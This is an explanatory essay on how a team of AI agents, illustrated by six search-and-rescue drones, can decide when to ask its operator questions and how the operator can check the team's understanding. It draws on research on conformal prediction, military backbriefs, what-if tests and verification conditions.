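If some task is useful under every likely reading of the command, the drones can work on it while they wait for an answer. They need to decide what to do if no reply comes before that work runs out, and they should tell the operator this plan when they ask. The message might be: "We're searching the stream first. Should we then cover the most likely places or the whole valley evenly? Without a reply by 15:20, we'll take the most likely places."

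## Who in the team should ask, and how often?

Suppose all six drones are unsure whether to search the likeliest places first or cover the valley evenly. The wrong choice would delay the team by an expected 10 minutes, and a question takes 5 minutes of the operator's time. If each drone applies the ask-or-act rule separately, it compares 10 with 5 and asks. The operator then spends 30 minutes answering the same question six times, which is three times the expected delay. If one drone asked on behalf of the whole team, the operator would spend only 5 minutes.

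Separate decisions can also produce too few questions. Suppose nobody has said how many passes count as "searched", and each drone expects to lose 2 minutes by guessing. No drone will spend 5 minutes of the operator's time to save 2 of its own, so none of them asks, and together they lose 12. (Both examples value a minute of the operator's time the same as a minute of a drone's, which probably undervalues the operator.)

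When one answer would help several agents, the team should add up their expected losses and ask if

Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) × Lᵢ > c

The symbols mean the same as in the rule for one agent, except that each agent i has its own p and L. A loss that the whole team shares, like the 10 minutes in the first example, counts only once.

The orchestrator is well placed to do this sum, so the drones should send their open questions there instead of to the operator. It can then merge questions that one answer would settle. If drone 2 asks whether the playing field belongs to the school and drone 5 asks how close it may fly to the building, the orchestrator may be able to settle both by asking the operator, "Why should we stay clear of the school?" But questions with similar wording can need different answers, as when a drone above the hut and a drone beside the school both ask, "May I fly lower?"

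The orchestrator also has to pass the answer to all six drones, preferably in the operator's own words. If only drone 2 learns that the problem is noise during an exam, the other five will keep whatever distances they guessed.

### Which question should come first?

Even after merging, several questions may be waiting for the operator. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models agents that share one person, who can answer one question at a time. It proves that no priority score based on each task alone can always pick the best question to answer next.

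Its example starts with two tasks. Task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the missing detail in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10 percent chance. The person should answer A's question first. The example then adds task C, which is the least urgent but which only the person can settle. The person should now answer B first and let A's agent search, even though neither A nor B has changed. The search will probably succeed, which would leave the person free to answer C.

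The study's remedy is to estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by sharing the person, and to count that delay against asking. In simulations, this saved 2.3 percent with four tasks and 12.1 percent with 48, compared with a policy that ignored such delays. For six drones, the exact order of the questions probably matters little. Merging duplicate questions should matter more, but the simulations don't test this because every task in them lacks a different detail.

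The study also recommends letting an agent withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. In one calculation for a single agent, this option raised the operator's chance of having to answer from 50 to 75 percent, because the agent asked immediately instead of searching first. The total cost still fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, because the task finished sooner. Asking few questions therefore does not always make good use of the operator.

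### Orchestrator, specialists or both

*MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested which agents should be allowed to ask. In its system, an orchestrator receives a customer's request and passes it to one of five specialists, for restaurants, hotels, trains, attractions or taxis. Only the specialists can search the databases. The researchers ran each arrangement five times on 1,000 customer-service dialogues from MultiWOZ 2.4, with GPT-4o playing both the agents and the customer.

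| Who may ask the customer | Average success | Best of five runs | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 53.7% | 54.5% | 6.53 |
| Specialists only | 54.9% | 55.6% | 5.53 |
| Orchestrator only | 55.5% | 57.1% | 5.11 |
| Both | 58.4% | 62.3% | 4.86 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.8 points comes from comparing the best runs. Comparing the averages gives a fairer figure of 4.7 points, which is still too large to be luck. The gains from letting only one level ask are much less certain because the runs varied so much.

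Asking at both levels probably works best because the orchestrator and the specialists can notice different missing details. When a customer wants to book dinner, the orchestrator asks how many people are coming, which matters for any booking. It leaves the cuisine to the restaurant specialist, which can look up the Italian restaurants with a free table and offer a choice. The conversations also became shorter, presumably because the agents collected the details early instead of finding out later that something was missing.

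The orchestrator's general questions seem to matter most. Removing its instructions for handling vague goals and unclear references lowered success from 58.4 to 52.2 percent. Removing the specialists' questions about missing or vague details lowered it only to 56.2 percent.

In the valley, the orchestrator should ask what the search is for, since the answer affects every drone. A drone should ask about what only its camera shows, such as fresh footprints leading to a locked barn. But MAC's specialists work on a request one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when six agents have questions at once. A language model also judged whether each dialogue had succeeded, and the customers were simulated. Real ones might be less patient.

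### Questions between agents

Many questions don't need to reach the operator. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAsk*, treat every message between agents as a possible point of failure. They had annotators examine 824 logs from multi-agent systems and sort the message errors into four types.

| Error | Share | What it might look like in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | 36.8% | The orchestrator swaps two digits in the ford's position |
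| Data gap | 29.1% | A drone's task omits the landing time |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | Two drones take "the hut" to mean different buildings |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | A drone without a thermal camera gets a thermal search |

AgentAsk is a small language model that reads each message and either lets it through or asks one of the agents a short question. It first learned by imitating a stronger model's decisions about when to ask, whom to ask and what to say. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for questions that settled a problem and penalised it for asking too often or asking questions that needed a follow-up. The reward also depended on whether the team completed its task, and this counted for more as training went on.

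The researchers added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The abstract reports gains of up to 4.69 percent with less than 10 percent extra cost and delay, but those figures come from different models. The 4.69 is the largest average gain with GPT-5 asking the questions. On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-5 added 29 percent to the running time and 34 percent to the cost, while the small model added 8 and 4.9 percent. The small model is still the better choice, since it achieved most of the gain.

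A single question was enough for 82.5 percent of the data gaps that AgentAsk asked about, but for only 49.5 percent of the capability gaps. If a drone lacks a thermal camera, for example, asking about the camera doesn't provide one.

These benchmarks consist of problems with known answers, so they test whether information gets lost between agents, but not whether the operator supplied it. Drone 3 can ask the orchestrator which hut it meant. But if the operator never said, the orchestrator can only guess, and drone 3 may mistake the guess for the operator's decision. The orchestrator's answer therefore needs a note of where it came from, just like an entry in the team's record of decisions.

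Teammates can answer questions about the valley and the progress of the search, such as whether the footbridge is down or who has covered the north bank, but only the operator knows why the school matters or how much complete coverage is worth compared with an early find. Deng and colleagues make a similar division when prompting their question-asking model. They instruct it to ask only about the user's intent, never about data that tools can retrieve, and not to repeat a question. A drone should count its teammates among those tools, and so not ask the operator for information they can provide.

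But teammates' answers can mislead. In *CommCP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put pairs of robots into 70 simulated homes and gave each robot three questions to answer, such as whether the washing machine was on. The robots reported objects that might help their partner and answered each other's questions when they were confident. They finished in 445 seconds on average, compared with 594 for robots that explored by a simple rule without communicating. Without the filter that held back doubtful reports, the robots did about as well as a version of the system with no communication. The filter uses conformal prediction, a method robots can also use to decide when to ask a person.

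### Setting a cut-off from past cases

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in an early system for single robots called KnowNo. The drones could apply it as follows:

1. Collect past commands for which the operators have said what they meant. Suppose there are 19.
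2. Have the language model score the possible readings of each command, and note the score it gives the right one.
3. Choose a target rate, such as 90 percent. Rank the 19 scores from highest to lowest and take the 18th, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose it is 0.22. That is the cut-off.
4. For a new command, keep every reading that scores at least 0.22.
5. If one reading remains, act on it. If more than one remains, ask the operator to choose.

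Suppose the model gives likeliest-first a score of 0.70, even coverage 0.25 and everything else 0.05. Two readings pass the cut-off, so the drones ask. If the scores were 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, only one reading would pass and the drones would act without asking.

The method works because, if the new command comes from the same mix as the 19 old ones, the score of its right reading is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with theirs. The probability that it ranks in the top 18, and so passes the cut-off, is 18/20, or 90 percent. This holds even if the scores are inaccurate. If a model is often confident in the wrong reading, the right readings will have scored low in past cases. That lowers the cut-off, so more readings pass it and the robot asks more often.

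A robot's task usually involves several decisions, so Ren and colleagues gave each past task the lowest score that the right option received at any step, and used these scores to set the cut-off. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it knew only in part. With a target of 75 percent, it succeeded in 74 percent of trials and asked for help at 58 percent of the steps. Without help, it succeeded in 38 percent of trials. In a kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85 percent chose the right plan 87 percent of the time and asked for help in 67 percent of trials. It completed only 76 percent of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, which partly explains the high rates of help.

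*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee is an average over many cases, and that it assumes past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose nine missions in ten are searches for lost walkers and the tenth is a dam release. If the drones keep the right reading 95 percent of the time for walkers and 45 percent for dam releases, they still meet the 90 percent target, but an operator clearing the valley for a dam release could not rely on the guarantee.

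The guarantee also requires the operator to answer correctly. The method doesn't account for the stakes, so doubt about where to start a strip can trigger a question as easily as doubt about the school. The team would still have to weigh the expected loss from not asking against the burden of asking.

### Extending the guarantee to a team

If each drone had a 90 percent rate, the team's rate would be well below 90 percent, as it was when the drones chose their readings separately. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, therefore set the cut-off for the whole team's mission. In their planner, S-ATLAS, the robots choose actions in turn, and each sees what the others have already chosen. They score each past mission by the lowest score that any robot's correct action received at any step.

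If more than one action passes the cut-off, the robot first asks its teammates to choose again in a different order. In one case, robot 1 couldn't decide between going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge that contained it. When robot 2 chose first, only the fridge passed. Reordering removed the doubt in two of the five cases the researchers tried, but it gives the robots no new facts. If the doubt remains after a set number of attempts, the operator picks one of the remaining actions.

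Wang and colleagues tested the planner on 110 simulated household missions with 1 to 15 robots. They turned reordering off, so every request for help went to a person. With GPT-3.5 choosing the actions, the plans were right in 94.6 percent of missions for a 90 percent target, and in 96.6 percent for a 95 percent target. Weaker models needed more help:

| Model | Decisions needing help, 90% target | Decisions needing help, 95% target |
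|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 40% |

If six drones made ten decisions each, they would ask about three questions at GPT-3.5's rate for the lower target and five at its rate for the higher one. At Llama 2's rate for the higher target, they would ask 24, which would take two hours of the operator's time at five minutes per question.

Giving each robot its own set of options also reduces the number of questions. The researchers compared S-ATLAS with a planner that treated two robots as one and chose from every combination of their actions. With Llama 3 and a 90 percent target, the combined planner needed help with 30 percent of decisions, and S-ATLAS with 8 percent. Separate sets also show the operator which robot needs help.

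Drones given a coarse command would probably need help more often than these figures suggest. The household missions were fairly explicit, for example "Deliver the potato to the sink", and the robots had the location of every object. Their uncertainty was mostly about the next action, whereas in KnowNo it was often about what the person wanted. However, six drones given the same coarse command will share many uncertainties, so one answer could resolve several requests for help. S-ATLAS has no step for merging those requests.

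The team guarantee assumes that the robots carry out their actions without error, that people give correct help, and that the past missions come from the same mix as the new one. Strictly, it also needs a fresh set of past missions for every new mission, and the tests used 30 in each set. Ren and colleagues adjusted the cut-off so that they could reuse a single set of 400 cases. Labelling those cases took between an hour and a half and four hours. A rescue service can spare that time, but it also needs 400 past commands with a record of what each one meant.

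### How many questions can one operator answer?

An operator who needs five minutes per question can answer at most twelve an hour, but delays become serious well before that. If questions arrive at random and some take much longer to answer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator turns to a question:

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time to answer a question and ρ is the share of the operator's time spent answering. Six drones that each ask one question an hour take up half the operator's time, and each question waits 5 minutes. At ten questions an hour the wait is 25 minutes, but it falls to 2.5 minutes if the orchestrator can merge those ten into four. Every question therefore lengthens the wait for the rest of the team, which a drone applying the rule on its own would not account for.

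Research on drone swarms reports much larger numbers, but for a different job. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system designed to let one operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a field experiment on whether one operator could command more than 150. Neither number measures how many questions a person could answer while managing the vehicles.

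There is some evidence from workplaces that agents' questions can strain people's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites an internal study at Anthropic in which employees developed tools to triage competing requests from their agents. It also reports that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can change the point at which its AI customer-service agents pass a case to a person when it is short of staff. Neither example shows how many questions one person can handle. The paper's simulations include up to 48 tasks, but the simulated person always answers correctly, no matter how many questions came before.

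Without a measured limit on questions, a team should probably ask most of them before take-off, when one answer can still change every drone's plan. During the search, it should interrupt the operator only when a drone can't safely continue on a stated assumption. The orchestrator can save the rest for the operator's next check-in, because people often answer several questions at once. If a drone loses contact with the orchestrator but can still reach the operator, it should ask the operator urgent questions directly.

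## How can the operator check the team's understanding before it acts?

Agents can ask only about the gaps they notice. A drone that assumes someone is lost in the valley won't ask whether the operator is looking for a person. The operator can still catch such a mistake before take-off by having the drones show how they understood the command. Some ways of doing this take seconds, but they reveal less than those that take much longer.

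### From repeating the command to rehearsing it

The quickest check is to have each drone repeat the command word for word. This would catch radio or speech-recognition errors, such as "pool" in place of "school", but it wouldn't show whether the drone understood the command, because a drone can repeat words without understanding them.

Restating the command in other words tests understanding a little more than repeating it word for word. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (Madison, McDowell et al., 2025) describes how US Army officers do this in a confirmation brief. Subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, outline their tasks and the end state, and explain how they will coordinate with other units. If a drone restates "Search the valley before dark" as "Find the missing walker before nightfall", an operator who wants the valley cleared for a dam release will see the error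 at once. But a language model can paraphrase almost any sentence without resolving its ambiguities. If the drone says "Check the valley by nightfall", the operator still doesn't know what it will look for.

A backbrief covers the plan itself. Madison and colleagues say it includes routes, timings, risks, extra resources and coordination with neighbouring units. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* says even the confirmation brief should expose gaps in the plan and differences between the commander's plan and the subordinates'. For the drones, a backbrief might be: "We're looking for a walker last seen at the ford at noon. Drones 1 and 2 start with the stream, drone 3 takes the path to the hut, and the others start on strips 7 to 9. A strip counts as searched after two thermal passes. No drone flies within 300 metres of the school building. We expect to leave strips 11 and 12 unsearched.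 Every drone lands by 17:40."

The operator might object that the pupils are sitting their exam in a tent on the playing field, or that strip 12 contains a climbing hut. Both objections concern details that the drones supplied themselves. A good backbrief consists mostly of such details, because the operator already knows the command.

An orchestrator can give a perfect backbrief and still send its subagents faulty tasks. Whitworth and Hone (2007), in *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent*, proposed that a commander judge the orders written two and three levels further down. The commander marks a point on an unnumbered line between "minimally" and "totally" to show how well an order conveys the original intent, and a computer converts the mark to a score out of 100. Eight to ten detailed questions follow, on matters such as urgency, locations and boundaries. They had not yet tried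 the method in a genuine command situation, so their paper doesn't show how many errors it finds. An operator could still apply the basic idea by reading one or two of the tasks the orchestrator sent, as well as its backbrief.

Armies also rehearse plans before carrying them out. According to *Types of Rehearsals*, an older military training text, a backbrief helps to clarify the commander's intent but exposes fewer problems than physically acting out the plan. The text criticizes the 38 percent of task forces at the training centers that used backbriefs as their only rehearsal. Fawley (2025), in *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*, reports that the US Army's 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment holds more than 24 combined arms rehearsals a year, in which units check that their actions fit together. The regiment relies on them especially to make up for incomplete or rushed orders,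 which have much in common with brief, high-level commands.

Drones can rehearse a plan in a simulator. A simulated run might show that drones 4 and 6 both reach the small landing site at 17:38, a conflict the operator could easily miss in a spoken plan. But the run shows only what happens in the conditions someone programmed, and the easiest run to program is one in which the plan works. To see what the drones would do if the plan fails, the operator needs a what-if test.

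| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the command | Lost or altered words | Any misunderstanding of the words |
| Restating it | A plainly wrong aim | Details the restatement leaves open |
| Backbrief | Wrong places, times or definitions; forgotten tasks | Choices the drones will make if the plan fails |
| Simulated run | Clashes between drones; too little time or battery | Events missing from the simulation |
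| What-if test | Different priorities once the plan fails | Situations nobody imagined |

### How drones can agree on the plan and still differ

The company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had briefed their plans back before he surprised them, and many still chose something their superior did not want. A small calculation shows how this can happen to drones. Suppose each drone scores its options by

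score = w × F + (1 − w) × C

where F is how much an option helps to find someone early, C is how much it helps to cover the valley, and w is the weight the drone puts on an early find. Drone 2 has a weight of 0.9 and drone 5 has 0.55. With invented values for F and C, they score four options like this:

| Option | F | C | Drone 2 | Drone 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At take-off: likeliest-first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
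| At take-off: even coverage | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| In fog: wait by the stream for it to lift | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| In fog: search the clear upper slopes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

At take-off, drones 2 and 5 both prefer to search the most likely places first, so they can truthfully give the same restatement and backbrief, and the operator will approve both. But when fog fills the bottom of the valley, drone 2 waits by the stream and drone 5 leaves for the upper slopes.

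Language-model drones don't usually calculate with explicit weights, but chance, or a message that only one drone received, can change a close decision in the same way. A drone can restate a command using only its words, but to choose between two of the command's aims it needs a ranking, which the command may not give.

### A what-if test for six drones

Shattuck's two kinds of surprise, a blocked plan and an early success, suit drones as well, and the test can run in six steps.

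1. Write a few situations that upset the plan. One might be fog along the stream, and another an early sighting of the walker. The operator's intent should contain enough to guide an answer, or the test will measure guessing.
2. Have the operator write down what each drone should do, the reason, and any alternatives that would also be acceptable. This has to happen before the operator sees any answers, because a fluent explanation can make almost any choice look reasonable.
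3. Put the situation to each drone separately, with the information it would have in flight. No drone should see the operator's answer or a teammate's.
4. Compare the actions, and then the reasons.
5. Put all six answers together and check whether they make one workable plan.
6. Correct the command or the team's record of decisions, and test again with a new situation.

Agents have a practical advantage over officers in the third step. Software can copy a drone's current context, ask the copy the question and then delete it, so the imaginary fog bank never enters the real drone's context. The operator can also ask several copies the same question to see whether their answers vary.

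Suppose the situation is: "It is 15:40. Drone 2 sees the walker by the stream, sitting up and waving. Four strips are unsearched. What do you do?" The operator wants drone 2 to stay with her, one other drone to relieve it, and the rest to land, because nobody else is missing and a rescue helicopter will need the airspace.

| Drone | Action | Reason | Comparison with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
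| 1 | Land | She was the only person missing | Match |
| 2 | Stay and send her position | Rescuers need to find her | Match |
| 3 | Land | Battery at 30 percent | Same action by coincidence |
| 4 | Finish strip 8 | Somebody else may be hurt | Mismatch |
| 5 | Relieve drone 2 | Its battery will run low | Match on its own |
| 6 | Relieve drone 2 | Its battery will run low | Match on its own |

Drone 3 would have carried on searching with a full battery, so its answer should not count as understanding. Drones 5 and 6 each gave an acceptable answer, but both would go where the operator wanted only one drone. The fifth step matters because comparing each drone's answer with the operator's can't reveal this problem.

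The operator could now tell the team that only one person is missing, that the search ends when they find her, and that drone 5 is the relief. A new situation, such as drone 6 finding an injured cyclist, would then be a better test than repeating the first one, which all six drones could pass by reciting the correction. If drone 1 says it would land because the team has found someone, it hasn't understood that the search continues until they find the missing woman.

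### What thirty clean answers prove

Suppose the team would depart from the operator's intent in a share r of the situations it might meet. The probability that it gets through n independent test situations without a mismatch is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Situations without a mismatch | Mismatch rate could still be as high as |
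|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After 30 situations without a mismatch, the true mismatch rate could still be about 10 percent. An operator has time for about three situations before dark, and after three without a mismatch, the team could still misunderstand more than half the time. Asking six copies of one model about the same five situations produces 30 answers, but the copies will tend to pass or fail together, so the upper limit on the mismatch rate is closer to the 45 percent for five situations than to the 10 percent for 30.

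The calculation also assumes that the test situations are typical of what the team will meet. An operator who invents them will mostly think of fog, batteries and an early find, which a careful operator would already have mentioned in the command. A rescue service could do better by drawing situations at random from the surprises in its old mission logs. It could test the drones on 300 of them overnight, but it would need an operator's answer to each, and those answers might not suit today's search.

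A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. Drone 4's plan to finish strip 8 is clearly a misunderstanding, and the operator can correct it in one sentence, however common such mistakes are overall. For a single mission, the operator should use what-if tests mainly to find such mistakes, and should not treat a pass as strong evidence that the team understands the command.

### Why a drone may not do what it said

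A drone that answers a what-if question correctly on the ground may act differently in the air, because the question states the important fact. A drone told that someone is lying on the playing field only has to decide what to do. In flight, it first has to recognise a person in a grainy picture and connect the sight with an instruction it received two hours earlier. By then its context may contain thousands of position reports. Being asked also alerts the drone that a decision is due, and it gets no such prompt in flight.

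A drone's answer and its later action can also differ by chance. If a drone would wait by the stream in 80 percent of such cases, it will probably say it would wait when asked once, but it may still leave for the upper slopes during the mission.

The reason a model gives when asked may also not describe what produced its choice. Comparing reasons still helps, because a wrong one often exposes a false assumption, but a right one is weaker evidence that the model understood the command. The team's actions may also differ from what the model chose in the test, because a flight controller or rule checker might overrule the model, or its supplier might update it before the mission.

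For the few situations that matter most, the operator can combine the test with a simulated run. The drone flies a long simulated search with its real software, and the figure on the playing field appears unannounced halfway through. If the drone's action matches the answer it gave earlier, the operator has more reason to rely on that answer. If it flies straight past, the camera software may be at fault, in which case explaining the intent again won't help.

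### Scoring shared understanding

Researchers have also tried to score shared understanding. In a simulated law enforcement task in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007), the leader and the subordinates ranked the same courses of action, and the correlation between their rankings was the score. This was the experiment in which stating priorities worked better than prescribing actions.

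One common way to correlate two rankings is Spearman's formula:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between the two ranks of each option and n is the number of options. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Suppose the operator ranks five responses to the fog. Drone 2 gives the same ranking but swaps the fourth and fifth, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Drone 5 swaps the first and second and also scores 0.9. But drone 2 would do what the operator wants, while drone 5 would pick the operator's second choice. So before take-off, the operator should first check whether each drone's top choice matches their own. The correlation is still useful for summarizing how similarly the operator and a drone rank all the options, which may matter if the best one becomes impossible.

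Someone has to supply the options in such a ranking task. Swedish researchers developed the shared priorities instrument, in which team members write down what matters most for success and then rank the items themselves. The score measures how far their rankings agree. This method can reveal a concern that nobody would have thought to put on a list. But six copies of one AI model will probably write similar items and rank them similarly, so they would score well even if the operator would have ranked the items quite differently. The score is therefore only meaningful for an AI team if the operator takes part in the ranking.

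*How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gives the commander a backbrief. The tool reads an intent written freely in ordinary language, picks out the relevant information and draws it for the commander to check. It then turns the intent into a computable measure of effectiveness, which a simulator can use to score each course of action in a war game. Normally, someone has to program the intent by hand before software can compare courses of action this way.

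They proposed a new measure of how well the tool understands an intent, and tried the results with platoon commanders of the Dutch army's 11th Airmobile Brigade. The commanders were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood, and they appreciated being able to check its interpretation. Their reaction suggests that officers would accept a backbrief in the form of a drawing. It doesn't show how many errors they would catch, which could be tested by planting mistakes in some of the drawings.

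If the software puts the 300-metre circle around the wrong school in the valley, the operator will probably see the mistake faster on a map than in a list of coordinates. The formula for a measure of effectiveness is harder to check by eye, but the operator could look at two simulated searches, say which is better, and check whether the formula ranks them the same way.

### Pass conditions for each subtask

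Operators can't inspect everything, so designers automate some of the checking. The parser in CommandSwarm checked only that a robot's plan had a valid form. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that checks the content of each agent's work. A planner model divides a job into subtasks and writes pass conditions for each one. Some conditions are short programs, and others are plain-language instructions that a second model uses to judge the work. The agents that do the work receive their own instructions and the earlier results they need, but not the original task.

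A subtask passes only if it meets every condition. If it fails, the agent tries again with an explanation of the failure, up to three times by default. After that, the planner writes a new plan, and the whole process can run for up to five rounds.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to carry out the subtasks. They compared VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 working alone and with a team whose checker had no planned conditions and judged each result only against the subtask's instructions.

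| Benchmark | VeriMAP | Team with a general checker | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several sources | 78.2% | 77.6% | 68.4% |
| Hard programming tasks | 40.5% | 28.4% | 36.5% |
| School mathematics | 93.6% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 41.2% | 29.0% | 40.8% |

Checking against planned conditions clearly beat a general check on the harder tasks. The advantage over a single strong model was smaller, and it almost vanished on Olympiad problems, although it was 9.8 points when OpenAI's o3 did the planning. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 64.6 percent on the questions needing several sources, compared with 84.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

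It is more worrying that VeriMAP passed wrong work in 55.4 percent of cases on the Olympiad problems. That figure seems to be a share of all the problems, because the corresponding figure for school mathematics, 6.4 percent, is exactly the share of problems that VeriMAP got wrong. If so, about 94 percent of its wrong Olympiad answers passed the checks. On hard programming tasks, where the planner wrote many more of its conditions as programs, only about 39 percent of the wrong answers passed. But there the checks also rejected correct work in 21.6 percent of cases, which wastes time on needless repeats.

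One Olympiad problem shows how a condition can catch a mistake that a general check misses. The task was to find a value of x that never solves a certain equation, whatever the value of a constant a. The agent rearranged the equation to isolate a, saw that this required dividing by zero when x is 2 or −2, and gave both as answers. The general checker approved them. In VeriMAP's plan, a later step received the original equation along with the two candidates, and that step's condition exposed the error. When x is −2, the equation holds for every a, so only 2 is right. The check worked because it used the original equation. A check on a drone's work should likewise compare the work with the operator's original words.

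For drone 3, the pass conditions could be two thermal passes over strips 5 and 6, no flight within 300 metres of the school, and a landing by 17:40. Software could check the planned route against all of these conditions before take-off and the actual flight against them afterwards.

### Tests the operator can confirm

In VeriMAP, the planner writes all the conditions, so if it misreads the command, it will write conditions for the wrong job. Someone therefore has to confirm the conditions themselves. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that for software, only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. The specification must then be presented in a way that suits a user who has little time and may not be trained to read one.

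An example is often easier to judge than a rule. Lahiri considers a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program might keep one 2 and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop both and return [1, 3, 4]. A user who hadn't noticed the ambiguity can answer immediately when asked whether [1, 3, 4] is right.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder around such questions. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, and asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly. Its score for a test is

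s = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

With eight candidate programs, a test that four pass and four fail scores 1, and a test that seven pass and one fails scores 1/7. The even split is more useful because it removes half the candidates whether the user marks the test as right or wrong. The user can also mark the test as undefined. TiCoder then discards the programs that don't match the user's answer. In one version, the user can also supply the correct output.

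In a study with 15 programmers, users of TiCoder judged the AI's code correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent without it, and reported less mental effort. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger test with four models and a simulated user on two sets of short programming tasks. Within five questions, the share of tasks on which the first program was right rose by about 46 percentage points on average. The simulated user's answers came from a reference solution, so this gain shows what the method could achieve with a user who makes no mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the workflow may fail when people can't tell whether a test is right, for example because it needs complicated testing software.

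The same score could be used to choose what-if situations for the drones. If the six drones split three to three on what to do in fog and five to one on what to do when a battery is low, the operator should answer the fog question first. But a situation on which all six agree scores zero, even if all six are wrong. TiCoder has the same weakness when every candidate program is based on the same misreading. The operator should therefore include at least one situation where a mistake would be serious, such as the person on the playing field, even if the drones seem to agree about it.

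Unlike examples, formal statements apply to every case, but people find their gaps harder to see. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated testing then showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

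Safety rules for drones can lead to the same mistake. Six drones that never leave the ground satisfy both "No drone flies within 300 metres of the school" and "No strip counts as searched without two passes". One way to find such gaps is to introduce an error into an example the user has approved and check whether the specification rejects it. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts the correct examples, and measures its completeness by the share of spoiled ones it rejects. The operator could approve one simulated search, and software could then make ten bad copies, for instance by deleting strip 8 or delaying a landing until after dark. If the conditions reject only seven, the other three show which conditions are missing.

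Information can also get lost between the user's answer and the formal statement. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) studies when clarified details survive translation into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but without human users. *Distill* (2026) involves people, starting from their descriptions of a robot's task and example runs they have made by hand, then guiding them through refining the runs to bring out what they really wanted. It is safest for the operator to confirm the final condition that the drones will obey, translated back into a sentence or a picture, because it may lack something that an earlier draft contained.

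### When every part passes

Suppose drone 3 searches strip 5 at 15:00 and strip 6 at 16:00, with two good thermal passes over each. The walker is in strip 6 until 15:30, when she wanders into strip 5. Both strips meet their pass conditions and show as searched on the map, but nobody has seen her.

No condition on a single strip can catch this, because the fault lies in the relation between two strips. The team needs a condition on the whole search, such as covering neighbouring strips within a few minutes of each other or watching the boundary between them. Agents that never see the overall task, like those in VeriMAP, would struggle to suggest such a condition. The parts can also fit together and still serve the wrong aim. If the operator wants to find a smouldering campfire, a careful search showing that there is nobody in any of the twelve strips may be no use.

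The operator can look for such failures by asking, "What result would disappoint me even if every strip were green?" One answer might be a complete map that arrives after the rescue team has gone home. The orchestrator can turn the answers into conditions for the whole mission and confirm them with the operator. A separate agent that has read the operator's words but not the plan could propose more conditions, much as Cognition's reviewer starts without the coder's history.

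### Is the check worth the time?

A check saves time on average if

P(misreading) × P(the check catches it) × loss > time spent on the check

Take a 15 percent chance that the team has misread the command and a loss of 50 minutes if it has. A backbrief that takes three minutes and catches 60 percent of misreadings saves 4.5 minutes on average, so it is worth having. That leaves a 6 percent chance of an undetected misreading. If a what-if test takes the operator another six minutes and catches half of what remains, it saves only 1.5 minutes. But if the remaining misreading would send a drone low over the exam, which the operator considers as bad as losing 500 minutes, the test saves 15. (All these figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the catch rates for teams of AI agents.)

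What a drone does after it finds someone or loses radio contact changes little from one search to the next, so a rescue service can test those cases at length in training. On the day of a search, the operator then needs to check only one or two situations that depend on that day's aim.

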